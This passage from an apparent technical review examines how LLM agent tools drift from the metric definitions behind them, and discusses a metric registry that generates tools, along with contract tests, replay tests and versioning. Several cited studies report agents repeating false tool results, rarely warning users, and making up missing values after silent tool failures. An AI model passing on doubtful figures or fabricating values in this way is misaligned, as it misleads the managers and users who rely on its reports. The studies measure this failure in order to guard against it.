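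The false 25% improvement in the crash rate is within the range that Kraishan tested, but it is probably harder to spot. Some of the planted errors contradicted something the agent could see, such as a fuel level higher than the tank could hold, but a crash rate of 0.3% does not. The planted fault also occurred only once per trial, and later calls worked normally. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that later calls in such tests may or may not reveal the truth to the agent. A drifted handler gives the same kind of wrong answer every time.

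The wrong values had little effect on the final state of Kraishan's simulated systems, because a number that an agent only reads affects its answer to the user but not its actions. The error still matters to a manager who asks for a crash rate, since the number is all the manager wants from the agent.

Agents also pass on results that they have reason to doubt. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with altered tool results. The models repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases when it came from a web search and in 35.5% when it came from an arithmetic program. Four larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, still repeated about half of the false search results. Two Qwen models noted a conflict while reasoning in at least 87.9% of the arithmetic cases where they then gave the wrong answer. Across the search and arithmetic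 tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated false content included a warning to the user.

Instructions helped somewhat here, unlike in Kraishan's test. When Yang and colleagues told six models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, the share of false arithmetic results the models repeated fell from 40.2% to 30.4%. But the models could do most of that arithmetic themselves. They repeated false search results more often when the question was about a fact that changes quickly, and no model could know a private company's crash rate from yesterday without looking it up.

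In longer tasks, agents can pass a wrong value from one tool call to a later one. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, replaced some tools in a simulated shop with ones that silently returned nonsense, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. Agents used the returned value as an argument in a later call in 42.2% of cases, but never used an error message that way. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026), when a tool reported success but returned nothing usable, agents made up the missing value in up to 46.5% of cases, compared with at most 1.2% when the tool reported an error.

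Since models are unreliable at this, some developers check the values with other software. *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026) describes a deployed system in which a data source switched without notice from percentages to decimals, so 75 became 0.75. A monitoring agent that reviewed the logs in batches caught the change because the whole distribution of values had shifted. A fall from 0.4% to 0.3% would be much harder to distinguish from ordinary variation.

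Tests can catch smaller changes if someone chooses the inputs with the change in mind. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, studied code that needed repair after updates to Python, Node.js and SQLite. Tests with typical inputs missed 41.0% of the wrong repairs. Adding one input based on the update's release note cut this to 6.5%, though for programs that GPT-5.6-luna wrote freely, the rate fell only from 71.3% to 48.1%. In the crash-rate example, the old and new handlers give the same result unless the test day includes at least one background crash, so whoever writes the test has to know that the change involves background crashes.

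## Interface-as-code: declaring a metric once and generating its tool

The false 25% improvement in the crash rate appeared because the engineers had defined the metric twice and then edited only one definition. In REGAL, Agrawal's design, engineers define a metric once, in a version-controlled file or store called a registry, and a program generates the agent's tool from that entry. Agrawal calls this pattern "interface-as-code".

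### The registry entry and the compile step

A REGAL entry holds a stable identifier, a plain-language description, a function that retrieves the metric's stored results, the platforms or environments the metric covers, an access category, and a caching policy. When the server starts, a compile step turns each entry into a tool. It generates the argument schema and the description for the model, attaches the rule for who may call the tool, and uses the metric's volatility (how quickly its value changes) to set how long the server may reuse a result.

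Agrawal prints no sample entry, so the one below is purely an illustration and not part of REGAL. It uses YAML, a plain-text format for settings, with made-up field names:

```yaml
crash_rate:
  version: 1
  description: >
    Crashed sessions divided by all sessions,
    for one platform and one day, as a fraction.
  formula: count(crashed) / count(all)
  retrieve: stored_result
  platforms: [ios, android]
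  period: day
  access: app_quality
  volatility: daily
```

Agrawal's list does not include the `formula` line. In REGAL, the data pipeline calculates the metric in advance, and the retrieval function only looks up the result. Putting the formula in the entry lets one file control both the pipeline and the tool. A company that kept the formula in the pipeline's code would again have to edit two places.

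From this entry, the compile step could produce the following:

```
TOOL DEFINITION (generated)               HANDLER (generated)

name: get_crash_rate                      def get_crash_rate(platform, date):
description: Crashed sessions divided         require_access("app_quality")
  by all sessions, for one platform           return cached("24h", lookup,
  and one day, as a fraction.                     "crash_rate", version=1,
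arguments:                                        platform=platform, date=date)
  platform: "ios" or "android"
  date: YYYY-MM-DD
```

The definition matches the hand-written one word for word, so the two tools are indistinguishable to the model. But the handler now checks that the caller is allowed to see app-quality data and then returns the stored result for that platform and day, instead of counting anything itself. It uses the cache if it fetched the same result within the past 24 hours. The `date` argument comes from `period: day`. A team that declares 40 daily metrics gets 40 tools that all use the same date format and check access.

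Real metrics need more detail than this. *GROUND* (2026) shows part of a semantic layer for car dealers' repair work. Its entry for service revenue adds up what customers paid for labour and parts, includes only orders that pass required filters, such as being closed, and lists the ways a user may break the figure down, such as by region or vehicle make. To avoid a common mistake, the entry for the number of repair orders counts distinct order numbers instead of rows. The table has one row for each line of an order, so counting rows would count an order for brakes and tyres twice.

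*GROUND* also lists customer lifetime value, a metric the company has not defined, with an instruction not to invent a formula for it. In REGAL, a metric without an entry has no tool.

### Changing the formula

Suppose the mobile team again decides to leave out background crashes. This time the engineer edits the registry, and a colleague reviews the change as a diff, a listing in which minus signs mark the old lines and plus signs the new ones:

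```diff
 crash_rate:
-  version: 1
+  version: 2
   description: >
-    Crashed sessions divided by all sessions,
+    Sessions that crashed on screen, divided by all sessions,
     for one platform and one day, as a fraction.
-  formula: count(crashed) / count(all)
+  formula: count(crashed and not in_background) / count(all)
   retrieve: stored_result
   platforms: [ios, android]
```

The reviewer can compare the new description with the new formula because they are a few lines apart. When the engineer edited the hand-written handler, the change was a single line of code, with nothing nearby to remind a reviewer that a description existed. An engineer can still forget to update the description in the declaration, since the compile step copies it without checking it, but the reviewer would then see the unchanged description just above the changed formula.

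After the merge, the server restarts and compiles the registry again:

| Part | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Argument schema | Platform and date | No change |
| Description | Counts all crashes | Counts only crashes on screen |
| Access rule | `app_quality` | No change |
| Cache | 24 hours, for version 1 results | 24 hours, for version 2 results |
| Result for iOS on 4 December | 0.4% | 0.3%, once the pipeline has recalculated it |

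The version number keeps the server from answering a new request with an old cached figure. The new description also changes the tool list, so an MCP server can notify subscribed clients. When the engineer edited only the hand-written handler, the tool list stayed the same, so there was no change to announce.

A manager who compares the new 0.3% with last week's printed report will still see a drop from 0.4%. But the agent now has a description that mentions only crashes on screen, so it might notice that the two figures measure different things.

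### Where the stored results come from

The generated handler can look up a crash rate only if the pipeline has already calculated it. REGAL's pipeline has three stages, which Agrawal names Bronze, Silver and Gold after an established pattern in data engineering. Bronze is a permanent archive of records as the sources sent them. Silver holds validated records in a common format. Gold holds the finished metrics and is the only stage the agent's tools read from.

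In the crash-rate example, the iOS app might mark a crash with `crashed: true` while the Android app sends an exit code. The Silver records would use one field for both, and Gold would hold a single number, 0.004, for iOS on 4 December.

The pipeline collects data differently depending on the source. Records in an issue tracker change over time, so the pipeline requests only those that have changed since it last ran. Event logs only grow, so the pipeline adds up the events over fixed periods. Other systems publish a complete copy of their data at intervals, and each copy replaces what the pipeline held for that period.

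Jobs like these sometimes fail and have to run again, which can count records twice. Suppose the nightly job stops after adding 40,000 of the day's 60,000 iOS sessions, then restarts. If it adds every record again, the table ends up with 100,000 sessions. The crash rate might barely change, because the duplicates inflate both crashes and sessions, but the session count would be two-thirds too high. Agrawal's pipeline avoids this by giving each record a fixed identity based on attributes such as its source, timestamp and platform. If a record with that identity already exists, the pipeline updates it instead of adding another, so running a job twice on the same input gives the same Gold results as running it once.

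Storing results in advance also creates a problem that the hand-written tool didn't have. That tool calculated each answer on request, so after the formula changed, it applied the new formula to every date. A Gold store could hold 0.4% for Friday 4 December, calculated with the old formula, and 0.3% for Friday 11 December, calculated with the new one. An agent that queried both dates would report the false improvement, even though both numbers came from the same tool.

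The company therefore has to recalculate its history when it changes a definition. REGAL's Bronze archive never changes, so the pipeline can apply version 2 to the old raw records and replace 0.4% with 0.3%. Agrawal writes that historical results "can be recomputed" but describes nothing that forces a company to do it. The illustrative handler does have a safeguard, because it looks up the version 2 result. Until the pipeline has recalculated a given day, the lookup finds nothing and returns an error, which agents notice far more often than a wrong number.

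The company can recalculate the metric only as far back as the raw records allow. If the phones began reporting `in_background` in October, no pipeline can remove background crashes from September's count. A similar loss could occur if the company adds up event logs on arrival and keeps only daily totals that don't separate background crashes from the rest. The archive has to keep the individual events so that the company can apply the new formula to them later.

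REGAL's alerts use the Gold results too. Agrawal reuses them because monitoring systems often calculate a metric differently for dashboards and alerts, so the two disagree. When a new result arrives, the database sends an event to a program that compares the result with a threshold. The program closes an alert only after the value has moved back past the threshold by a margin, so that the alert doesn't switch on and off while the value hovers near the threshold. For example, an alert that opens at a crash rate of 0.5% might close only below 0.45%.

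### Keeping the model out of the calculation

REGAL's central rule lets the model use computed data in its output but forbids the computation from ever depending on that output. If a manager tells the agent that crashes on test phones don't matter, the agent can mention this in its answer but can't change the stored 0.4% or the formula behind it.

Agrawal writes D for the fixed computation, P for the model's reasoning and G for the Gold results:

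```
D(input) → G        P(G) → Output        ∂D/∂P = 0
```

The last expression borrows the notation of calculus, where it would mean that D stays the same as P varies by tiny amounts. But P stands for a choice of model, prompt and reasoning strategy, and those can't vary by tiny amounts, so there is no derivative to take. Agrawal describes the expression as informal. The same idea in plainer notation is that, for any two choices P₁ and P₂,

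```
D(input, with P₁ in use) = D(input, with P₂ in use)
```

A company could test this by processing the same month of Bronze records before and after switching to a new model. The Gold results should be identical.

The rule protects the formula but not the data that goes into it. If the agent could also open tickets in the issue tracker, tomorrow's count of open tickets would include its own, so the metric would partly measure the agent's activity even though the computation followed the rule. Tools that only look up metrics avoid this problem, but Agrawal suggests letting future agents take limited corrective action, which would introduce it.

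### Older forms of the idea

Programmers were generating matching code from a single declaration long before LLMs. When programs on different computers need to call each other, engineers can list the calls and their data types in an interface definition language, and a generator produces code for both sides. gRPC, a widely used system for such calls, works this way. *From REST to MCP* (Mastouri, Ksontini et al., 2025) points to a similar precedent in Swagger Codegen and OpenAPI Generator, which produce code from OpenAPI files. These files describe the operations of a web API (the interface through which other programs use an online service).

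Infrastructure-as-code applies the idea to computer systems. Engineers declare in text files which servers and databases should exist, and Terraform creates or alters them to match. Changes to servers then go through the same review as changes to code.

Mannix, in *Designing Governable Agents*, argues that agents have lost some of the structure those systems provided. In a typed contract, the limits on a call are part of the interface, whereas an engineer can read a prompt and still not know what the system will do. The prose in a tool definition also matters more than it used to, because a model reads it to choose its tools. A misleading comment in a gRPC file might confuse a programmer, but it doesn't affect the generated code. A generator for agents has to get the prose right as well as the types.

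### Other ways to produce a tool

Several existing systems produce some or all of a tool from a declaration:

| Approach | What engineers write | What software derives |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written wrapper | Definition and handler | Nothing |
| Function signature | A function with a comment | The tool definition |
| OpenAPI generator | A description of a web API | The definition and the code that calls the API |
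| DADL | A YAML file for each API | The definition and the calls, at run time |
| Declared query | A query, its description and its arguments | The definition and the handler |
| Server over a semantic layer | Metric definitions | A query for each request |
| REGAL | Metric entries | A tool for each metric, with access and cache rules |

Hand-written wrappers are the most common kind of tool interface. Of the 116 official MCP servers that Mastouri and colleagues examined, 88.6% relied at least partly on the vendor's existing web API, and 92% of those did little more than pass requests to it. Only about 4.5% of the servers used a generator that worked from an OpenAPI file.

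A company can easily end up with several wrappers around the same function. In a hypothetical example from *Stop building your product three times* (Charrier, 2026), a shop adds an extra check for large refunds. The shop's own assistant gets the new rule at once, its MCP server gets it two weeks later, and another agent follows the old procedure for three months. Charrier's company, Bump.sh, sells a way to avoid this.

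Deriving the tool definition from the function removes some of the duplication. In the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK, a programmer marks a function as a tool, and the SDK takes the tool's name from the function's name, its description from the docstring, and its schema from the arguments' declared types. If an engineer renames the argument `platform` to `os`, the schema changes too. But the docstring is free text, so an engineer can change how the function counts crashes and leave the old description in place.

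#### Generating tools from OpenAPI files

AutoMCP, built by Mastouri and colleagues, provides the best measurements of how well generation works. Its basic version reads an OpenAPI file, determines how callers must authenticate, and writes a schema and a handler for each operation. The researchers ran it on 77 APIs and tested 2,190 of the resulting tools. Of these, 1,666 (76%) passed, meaning that the call succeeded and had the intended effect.

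The researchers traced the failures to errors and omissions in the OpenAPI files, not to the generator. Wrong or missing login details caused most of the failures (416). Other files gave an incomplete web address or left out a header that the API required. GitLab's file declared project IDs as whole numbers, although the service accepts them as text.

One such error can disable every tool for an API. None of the 81 GitHub tools or 151 Stripe tools in the sample worked at first. A repair program that uses an LLM to correct the files raised the number of working tools to 2,063 (94.2%). The 397 tools gained include all 232 from GitHub and Stripe. Three of the program's 19 corrections were wrong. In two of those, the LLM couldn't find the API's real address and filled in a placeholder. The repairs also broke 10 calls that had worked.

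A metric registry would spread its errors in the same way, but they would be harder to notice. An API rejects a call with the wrong login details, whereas a tool generated from a wrong formula returns a plausible number.

OpenAPI files also contain less than a metric registry. A file can declare that an operation named `crash-rate` returns a number, but the formula stays in the code behind the API, where someone can change it without changing the file. Mastouri and colleagues also found that generating one tool per operation can produce hundreds of tools for a large API. Filtering out some operations and merging others cut the median number of tools per API by a third.

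#### Interpreting a file at run time

Dunkel's DADL also starts from a description of a web API, written in YAML. A shared program reads this file and makes the calls it describes, so nobody has to generate or deploy a separate server for each API. An engineer can add an API by adding one file. The public collection has 1,833 tools for 20 services. Each tool can carry an access label, such as "read" or "dangerous", and hints about the API's quirks, such as which operation to call first.

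A reviewer can read a DADL file and work out every web address its tools can reach. But the agent's calculations are much less restricted than in REGAL. To save tokens, Dunkel's system shows the model only two tools, one that searches the collection and one that runs short JavaScript programs written by the model. This reduces the tool definitions in the context from about 142,000 tokens to about 1,000. The JavaScript tool would also let an agent fetch two daily crash rates and average them, repeating the mistake that gave 0.7% instead of 0.41%.

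Dunkel concedes that an API can change after someone has described it, and that DADL prevents this no better than a hand-written server does. This is in tension with the paper's claim that hints don't drift because they sit beside the tool definition. Keeping them there makes it easier for an engineer to update both, but the API's owner can still change the API without editing either.

#### Declaring a query

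Google's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* (2026) comes closer to REGAL, because its configuration file contains the calculation itself. In its format, the crash-rate tool would look roughly like this:

```yaml
kind: tool
name: get_crash_rate
type: postgres-sql
source: telemetry
description: >
  Crashed sessions divided by all sessions,
  for one platform and one day, as a fraction.
parameters:
  - {name: platform, type: string, description: ios or android}
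  - {name: date, type: string, description: YYYY-MM-DD}
statement: >
  SELECT AVG(crashed::int) FROM sessions
  WHERE platform = $1 AND day = $2::date
```

The model supplies the platform and date, and the server inserts them into a query the engineer has already written. A reviewer sees the description and the calculation together, as in the example registry entry.

The main difference is that the formula belongs to a tool rather than a metric. If the engineers add a second tool that compares crash rates between platforms, they have to repeat the calculation in its query, and a later change to one query doesn't update the other. The query also runs on request, so the company doesn't have to recalculate stored results, but it has no fixed record of what the tool returned on earlier days.

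A declared query can also leave many choices to the model. In an example from Google's documentation, the model chooses both the table and the columns. Google warns that such settings can let an attacker insert commands into the query, and recommends a list of permitted values.

Starburst's *Parameterized query tools usage examples* shows a similar format, with a tool that analyses customers by market segment. RAW Labs' *MXCP* resembles REGAL more closely because it puts access rules in the same file as the query. One rule in its examples removes salaries and social security numbers from the result unless the caller is an administrator. MXCP tools can also run Python code, but the YAML file then contains only the path to that code, so the description and the calculation are in separate files again.

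#### Tools over a semantic layer

A company with a semantic layer has already declared its metrics and may not need a second registry. *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics (2026)* distinguishes two ways to give a model access to a semantic layer. In the first, software uses the stored definitions to translate a structured request into a database query, so the model never writes the formula. In the second, the model receives the definitions as text and has to apply them itself. REGAL uses the first approach and restricts the model further by giving each metric its own tool.

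dbt, a widely used program for preparing company data, doesn't have that restriction. According to dbt's *Available tools*, its MCP server has one tool that lists all the metrics and another that queries them, with a choice of filters and groupings. This keeps the tool list short however many metrics there are, while REGAL's list grows with each new one. At the 250 tokens per tool implied by Dunkel's estimate for GitHub, 500 metrics would take up 125,000 tokens, unless the application deferred some of the definitions.

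With Snowflake's *CREATE MCP SERVER*, engineers declare a server in YAML, including a hand-written tool description and a pointer to a semantic view, Snowflake's form of semantic layer. According to Snowflake's guide to the server, the tool answers questions by generating a database query. An engineer can therefore change a definition in the view without updating the description that the agent reads.

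These servers often also offer tools that run arbitrary queries. dbt's server has one that runs any read-only query. *UModel (2026)* describes a server that gives access to monitoring data. One of its tools retrieves metrics, and another runs any query in PromQL, a query language for that data. An agent with both kinds of tool can bypass the declared metric by writing its own query.

### The evidence for REGAL

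REGAL's contribution is its combination of parts that, as Agrawal of Adobe acknowledges, already existed separately. Agrawal claims no new algorithm, and the evidence for the combination is one prototype and a case study.

The case study uses the question "Why did the iOS crash rate spike yesterday?" To answer it manually, an engineer would filter a dashboard, look up recent releases, search through tickets and change logs, and try to connect what they found. In the prototype, the agent called tools for metrics such as app stability and recent deployments, then wrote an explanation. Agrawal reports that this reduced a search across several systems to a single exchange. The case study involved only a small number of engineers and scenarios, and Agrawal gives no figures for the time saved or for how many explanations were correct. The missing accuracy figures matter because the tools supplied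 only the numbers, so any conclusion that a release had caused the crashes came from the model.

Agrawal did not measure tool drift. The paper has no count of mismatched tools with or without the registry, and no record of how many definitions changed during the trial. Agrawal also did not compare the prototype with a system that writes its own database queries, or with hand-written tools for the same metrics.

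Agrawal reports that retrieving a metric took less than a second when the Gold data fitted in memory, and that users spent most of their waiting time on the model. In simulations, raw logs used substantially more tokens than finished metrics. The paper gives no detailed figures for either result, though the second is easy to believe. If the record of one session took 50 tokens, a day's 60,000 iOS sessions would take 3 million, while the crash rate takes only a handful. But that saving comes from doing the calculation before the model sees the data, not from generating the tool, since the hand-written `get_crash_rate` also returned a single number.

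## Whether a single source prevents drift

With no measurements of drift, the case that REGAL prevents it rests on an argument. Agrawal writes that the registry addresses drift "by construction", because nobody has to keep a tool's definition and handler in step by hand. Jose (2026), in *HarnessAPI*, makes a stronger claim for a Python framework that also derives tools from a single source, calling drift "structurally impossible". Both arguments depend on four premises:

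1. The description in an entry agrees with the calculation in the same entry.
2. The compile step turns every entry into a tool that does what the entry declares.
3. The underlying data keep the meaning they had when someone wrote the entry.
4. Every agent works from the latest tool definition.

### Does the description match the calculation?

In REGAL, an engineer can still change a metric's calculation and forget to update its description, because the compile step only copies the text. HarnessAPI has the same gap. Each tool has a folder containing its handler and a file of typed inputs and outputs. The framework builds both an MCP tool and an ordinary web endpoint from those types, so the two schemas can't differ. Jose rules out this kind of drift, but the description is still free text. The framework looks for it first in a settings file, then in a second metadata file, then in the function's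 docstring (the comment at the top of the function), and otherwise uses the folder's name. If an engineer changes the handler and corrects its docstring, the model will still read the old description if the settings file contains one. Jose measured how much code the framework saves (44 lines instead of 170 across six tools) but didn't measure how many descriptions were wrong.

Tools that take their description from a docstring are a natural test of whether keeping text and code together prevents mismatches. Shi and colleagues had the data to run this test, because their detector recognises four ways of registering a tool, one of which reuses the docstring. However, they don't break down the inconsistent tools by registration method.

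The closest substitute for direct evidence is *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), which audited AgentDojo, a test environment with simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tools described in docstrings. At least 5 of the 25 tools that change data did not behave as their text described. One tool for editing scheduled payments can make a payment recurring but can't stop it recurring, and reports success either way. Another books a rental car and repeats the requested end time in its confirmation, but never stores that time.

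Keeping a docstring next to its code does not always prevent the two from disagreeing, as the calendar tool shows. Its docstring says that a cancelled event will "no longer appear in the calendar". The code marks the event as cancelled, which looks right when that function is read alone. But the two tools that list events ignore the mark and still show the event, so a reviewer would have to read all three functions to find the mistake.

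The audit's mismatch rate of one in five is a poor estimate for company tools, because AgentDojo's tools are simulations and the audit covered only those that change data. The audit does show that mismatches can persist even when descriptions are stored with the code. But it had no comparison group of tools with descriptions stored elsewhere, so it can't show whether storing them with the code makes mismatches rarer.

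At least one case outside AgentDojo looks like real drift. In the phone-company part of tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tests for agents, the line must be active, according to the docstring of the tool that adds mobile data. But the code that enforced this has been commented out. When Bellibatlu and colleagues asked for 40 GB on a suspended line, the tool added it and billed the customer $80.

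#### Generating the description too

A company can close part of this gap by generating the sentence as well as the formula. Suppose the registry defines each term once, with a test for the database and a phrase for the description:

```yaml
terms:
  crashed:   {test: crashed = true,         text: that crashed}
  on_screen: {test: in_background = false,  text: on screen}

crash_rate:
  numerator:   {count: sessions, where: [crashed, on_screen]}
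  denominator: {count: sessions}
```

The compile step can write "Sessions that crashed on screen, divided by all sessions" from the metric's formula and a list that pairs each test with a phrase. If an engineer deletes `on_screen` from the numerator, the formula counts background crashes again and the compiled sentence no longer includes "on screen". A person can still pair a test with the wrong phrase, but the company only has to check one short list of terms instead of a paragraph for every metric.

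Templates are less suited to generating advice, such as telling the model to use a tool for crashes but not for slow screens. *The Tool Description That Rotted While Your Agent Kept Calling It* recommends generating the argument list, types and required fields, and having people write what the tool is for and when to use it, though the handwritten text can also become outdated.

A company could check the remaining prose by running a detector like Shi and colleagues' DCIChecker on every change to the registry. In a test with artificial mismatches, DCIChecker caught all 40 descriptions that claimed too much, which is the fault in the drifted crash-rate tool, but only 26 of 40 that were too vague. A registry that contains the formula should make the comparison easier, since the detector wouldn't have to trace the calculation through helper functions. In Agrawal's own design, the registry entry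 contains only a lookup, so the detector would also need the pipeline's code.

Human review is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026) studied programmers who write a specification and have an AI agent implement it. Most read the specifications only in part or left the review to agents. The study also warns that when one agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three. An agent working from the false assumption that the company ignores background crashes could write a description, a formula and a test that all agree, and the detector would miss the error.

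### Is the compile step faithful?

A bug in the compile step affects every tool that uses the faulty part, while a bug in a hand-written wrapper affects one tool.

HarnessAPI generates a small wrapper function for each tool, and engineers can set a time limit in the tool's settings file. In the wrapper code that Jose prints, the limit applies only to tools that return a single result. A tool that streams its output has no time limit when an agent calls it through MCP, even if its settings file specifies a 30-second limit. This may or may not be deliberate, but it affects every streaming tool.

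Bugs do occur in this layer. In 16 of the MCP bug reports that Taraghi and colleagues classified, the server had incorrectly declared or registered a tool that existed in the code, for instance with a faulty name, schema or argument definition. Many of these bugs would at least stop the tool from working, but a compile bug can also let a tool run but return wrong numbers.

Suppose a bug in the compile step leaves the platform out of the label on each cached result. A manager asks for the iOS crash rate and gets 0.4%, which is correct. Another then asks for the Android rate and also gets 0.4%, although the correct figure is 0.6%. If the company has 40 metrics, all 40 tools can now return results for the wrong platform.

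The shared compile step also makes this kind of bug easier to find, and a single fix corrects all 40 tools. A test program can go through the registry, call every tool for both platforms, and compare each answer with the value in the Gold store. Engineers don't have to write 40 separate tests, because the registry already lists the metrics and their arguments. The program has to try both platforms in a row, because a test of iOS alone would pass. Engineers can also compile a small sample registry after each change to the compile step and compare the output with an approved version.

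### Do the data keep their meaning?

The registry controls what happens to the data after they arrive. It has no control over what other teams send.

At the invented company, the iOS app starts a new session each time someone opens it. Suppose the iOS team changes the app so that returning within 30 seconds continues the previous session. The next day, usage and the number of crashes (240) are unchanged, but the phones report 48,000 sessions instead of 60,000. The crash rate rises from 0.4% to 0.5% (240 / 48,000), and the agent tells managers that the app has become less stable.

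The description still reads "crashed sessions divided by all sessions", and the formula still calculates that. A careful reviewer would find nothing wrong, because only the meaning of "session" has changed, and the registry never defined it. Pan's *Tool Manifest Lies* gives a similar example, in which a payment system switches from cents to dollars and an agent's thresholds become wrong by a factor of 100.

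Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, measured how often tools change their answers without a change in the server's version. They recorded the responses of 59 tools on 16 public MCP servers, then repeated the same calls eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools changed by more than their normal variation:

| Tools | What changed | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Three weather tools | Forecasts and readings | New weather data |
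| Three file and reference tools | Wording of error messages | A supporting library, after a reinstall |
| One documentation recommender | The recommendations, increasingly over 55 days | Probably the online service behind it |

These changes are much milder than a redefined session. Weather tools should return new weather, and the changed error messages did not affect successful answers. The recommender is the most worrying case. Its answers eventually had nothing in common with the originals by the researchers' measure, but the researchers could not identify the cause. The study shows that unchanged software can start giving different answers because of something outside it.

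#### Contract tests

A contract test checks whether one team's system still provides what another team relies on. For the crash rate, the data team could write a test that opens the app, closes it, opens it again ten seconds later, and checks for two session records. If the iOS team has to run this test before each release, the test will fail under the new session rule before any manager sees a wrong figure. Pan recommends this arrangement because the people who maintain a data source often don't know that an agent depends on it.

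A contract has to cover behaviour to catch such a change. In *ToolContractGate*, Gupta (2026) built a program that checks each call against an approved contract, including the tool's version, the caller's permissions and the declared side effects. It detected all 35 faults in a synthetic test, while checking the argument schema alone detected 8. But every fault was visible in the call or its declared properties. Gupta treats a backend whose behaviour changes while its declarations stay the same as a separate problem.

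Bellibatlu and colleagues did test behaviour. For each tool, they turned the sentences the agent sees into conditions a program can check. The sentence about active phone lines, for example, became a rule that a call for an inactive line must return an error and change nothing. Their program then called the tool and compared the data before and after.

Writing the conditions was easier than choosing the test calls. The program detected 11 of 51 faults that the researchers planted in real tools and clearly missed 33. In 29 of those 33, a condition already covered the fault, but none of the test calls made the faulty tool behave differently. Some of those faults may have had no effect at all, so the true detection rate could be somewhat higher.

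#### Replaying a known answer

Another check is to store questions with known answers and ask them again on a schedule. Pan suggests doing this every night for the most important tools and raising an alert when an answer moves by more than a set tolerance. For the crash rate, such a test could look like this:

```
call:       get_crash_rate("ios", "2026-12-04")
expected:   0.0040     (240 / 60,000, counted from the raw records)
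tolerance:  ± 0.0002
```

The tolerance is there because phones that were offline on 4 December may upload their sessions days later. The table shows what the test does after several changes, assuming the pipeline has recalculated that day:

| Change | New result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Late uploads add 300 sessions, 3 of them crashed | 243 / 60,300 ≈ 0.00403 | Passes, as it should |
| The formula drops 60 background crashes | 180 / 60,000 = 0.00300 | Fails and raises an alert |
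| The tool returns a percentage | 0.4 | Fails and raises an alert |
| The pipeline discards 600 sessions shorter than one second, 6 of them crashed | 234 / 59,400 ≈ 0.00394 | Passes, although the metric has changed |

The missed change barely matters on 4 December but could matter a lot later. Suppose a bad release makes the app crash on opening. Of 60,000 sessions that day, 1,200 crash within the first second and another 240 crash later, so the true crash rate is 1,440 / 60,000 = 2.4%. The pipeline now discards the 1,200 short sessions and reports 240 / 58,800, or about 0.41%, so the agent would tell managers that it was an ordinary day.

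Engineers could catch this by keeping a frozen copy of the raw records for 4 December and running the pipeline on it after every change to their own code. Because no late records can enter a frozen copy, the test can check for exactly 240 crashes and 60,000 sessions.

Neither test would catch the iOS team's new session rule. The frozen records still follow the old rule, and the Gold store will keep returning 0.0040 for 4 December no matter how the phones count sessions today. To catch a change at the source, the company needs new data with a known answer. A test phone could open the app ten times each night, ten seconds apart, and crash it twice. If the pipeline reports fewer than ten sessions for that phone, something upstream has changed. The company would have to keep these sessions out of the figure managers see.

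The expected answer also has to come from somewhere other than the tool. If the engineers had recorded what `get_crash_rate` returned on the first night, a tool that was wrong from the start would keep passing. Counting from the raw records according to the description avoids this but takes more work. Pan says most teams skip replay tests because someone has to choose and maintain the expected answers.

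Adding more test calls doesn't help if none of them test the part of the tool that changed. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues used up to 512 stored calls per tool to detect replaced tools. One replacement calculated a property of a matrix incorrectly, but the test calls named matrices that nobody had created. Both the correct tool and the faulty one returned a message that the matrix did not exist, so the replacement passed every time.

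### Do agents use the latest definition?

Recompiling the registry updates the server, but a client may keep the old tool list for a while, and other old text can last much longer. Pan describes how, after a team renames a field, the tool definition has the new name but earlier messages, sample calls, retrieved documents and conversation summaries keep the old one, which the model may use instead.

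The crash-rate tool has the same problem after the switch to version 2. A saved prompt for the weekly report might contain a statement that the figure "includes crashes in the background". The compile step can't correct that statement because the prompt isn't in the registry.

*When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) measured how outdated text affects coding agents, which often read a file of project instructions before they start. In one condition, the file gave a test command that no longer ran any tests but still reported success, so a failed check could look like a pass. Claude Sonnet made 7.8 tool calls per run with the outdated command and 5.8 with the correct one, though the researchers treat this difference as exploratory. A manager with an outdated crash-rate prompt might not even see extra calls, because the tool would work normally and the agent would only explain the number incorrectly.

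Software can also keep using an old version. Gupta's program verifies the approved interface file only when it starts, so later edits to the file don't affect the program's decisions until it restarts. Jose's framework has an optional feature that replaces a tool's handler while the server is running, without changing the rest of the tool. The feature is meant for local development, but enabling it in a live system would again allow the separate edits that the framework was supposed to prevent.

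A company can reduce these problems by searching its saved prompts and examples for a metric's name whenever its definition changes. The tool could also return the definition's version with each number, so that an agent comparing 0.4% from version 1 with 0.3% from version 2 can see that the definitions differ. To test the whole system, engineers can replay recent agent tasks with their original prompts, as *The Tool Description That Rotted While Your Agent Kept Calling It* recommends, and check the final answers as well as the tool calls.

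### What generation changes

Generation removes some mismatches, moves others to a place where they are easier to check, and leaves the rest:

| Mismatch | Effect of generation | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| The schema and handler expect different arguments | Removed, if the compile step works | Compare compiled tools with approved output |
| Two tools calculate the same metric differently | Removed, if both use the same entry | Look for calculations outside the registry |
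| The description and formula disagree | Moved into one entry | Generate the text, or compare it with the formula |
| A wrapper contains a bug | Moved into the shared compile step | Compare every tool's answers with the Gold store |
| The source data change meaning | Left | Contract tests and new data with known answers |
| A prompt or session uses an old definition | Left | Search saved text and replay whole tasks |

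Agrawal lists formal verification of "tool-definition alignment" as future work, so REGAL does not yet prove the property its reasoning relies on. A proof could show that every argument in a schema reaches the lookup, or that the compile step never drops an access rule. It could cover the description only if the company wrote the description's meaning in a formal language, as the list of terms begins to do. A proof about the registry could not show that the iOS team still means the same thing by "session".

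## Versioning, pinning and re-approving tools that change

Engineers who compile their own registry can review each change before an agent sees it. An outside supplier can publish new versions of its tool without waiting for a customer's review. The customer's main chance to reject a change is in the client, which can compare the new tool definition with the approved one before letting the agent continue.

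### Four rules for a changed definition

Suppose the invented company buys `get_crash_rate` from a supplier, and an administrator approves it for the managers' agent. The client could follow one of four rules when the definition changes:

- **Accept everything.** The approval belongs to the tool's name, so it covers whatever the supplier publishes under that name.
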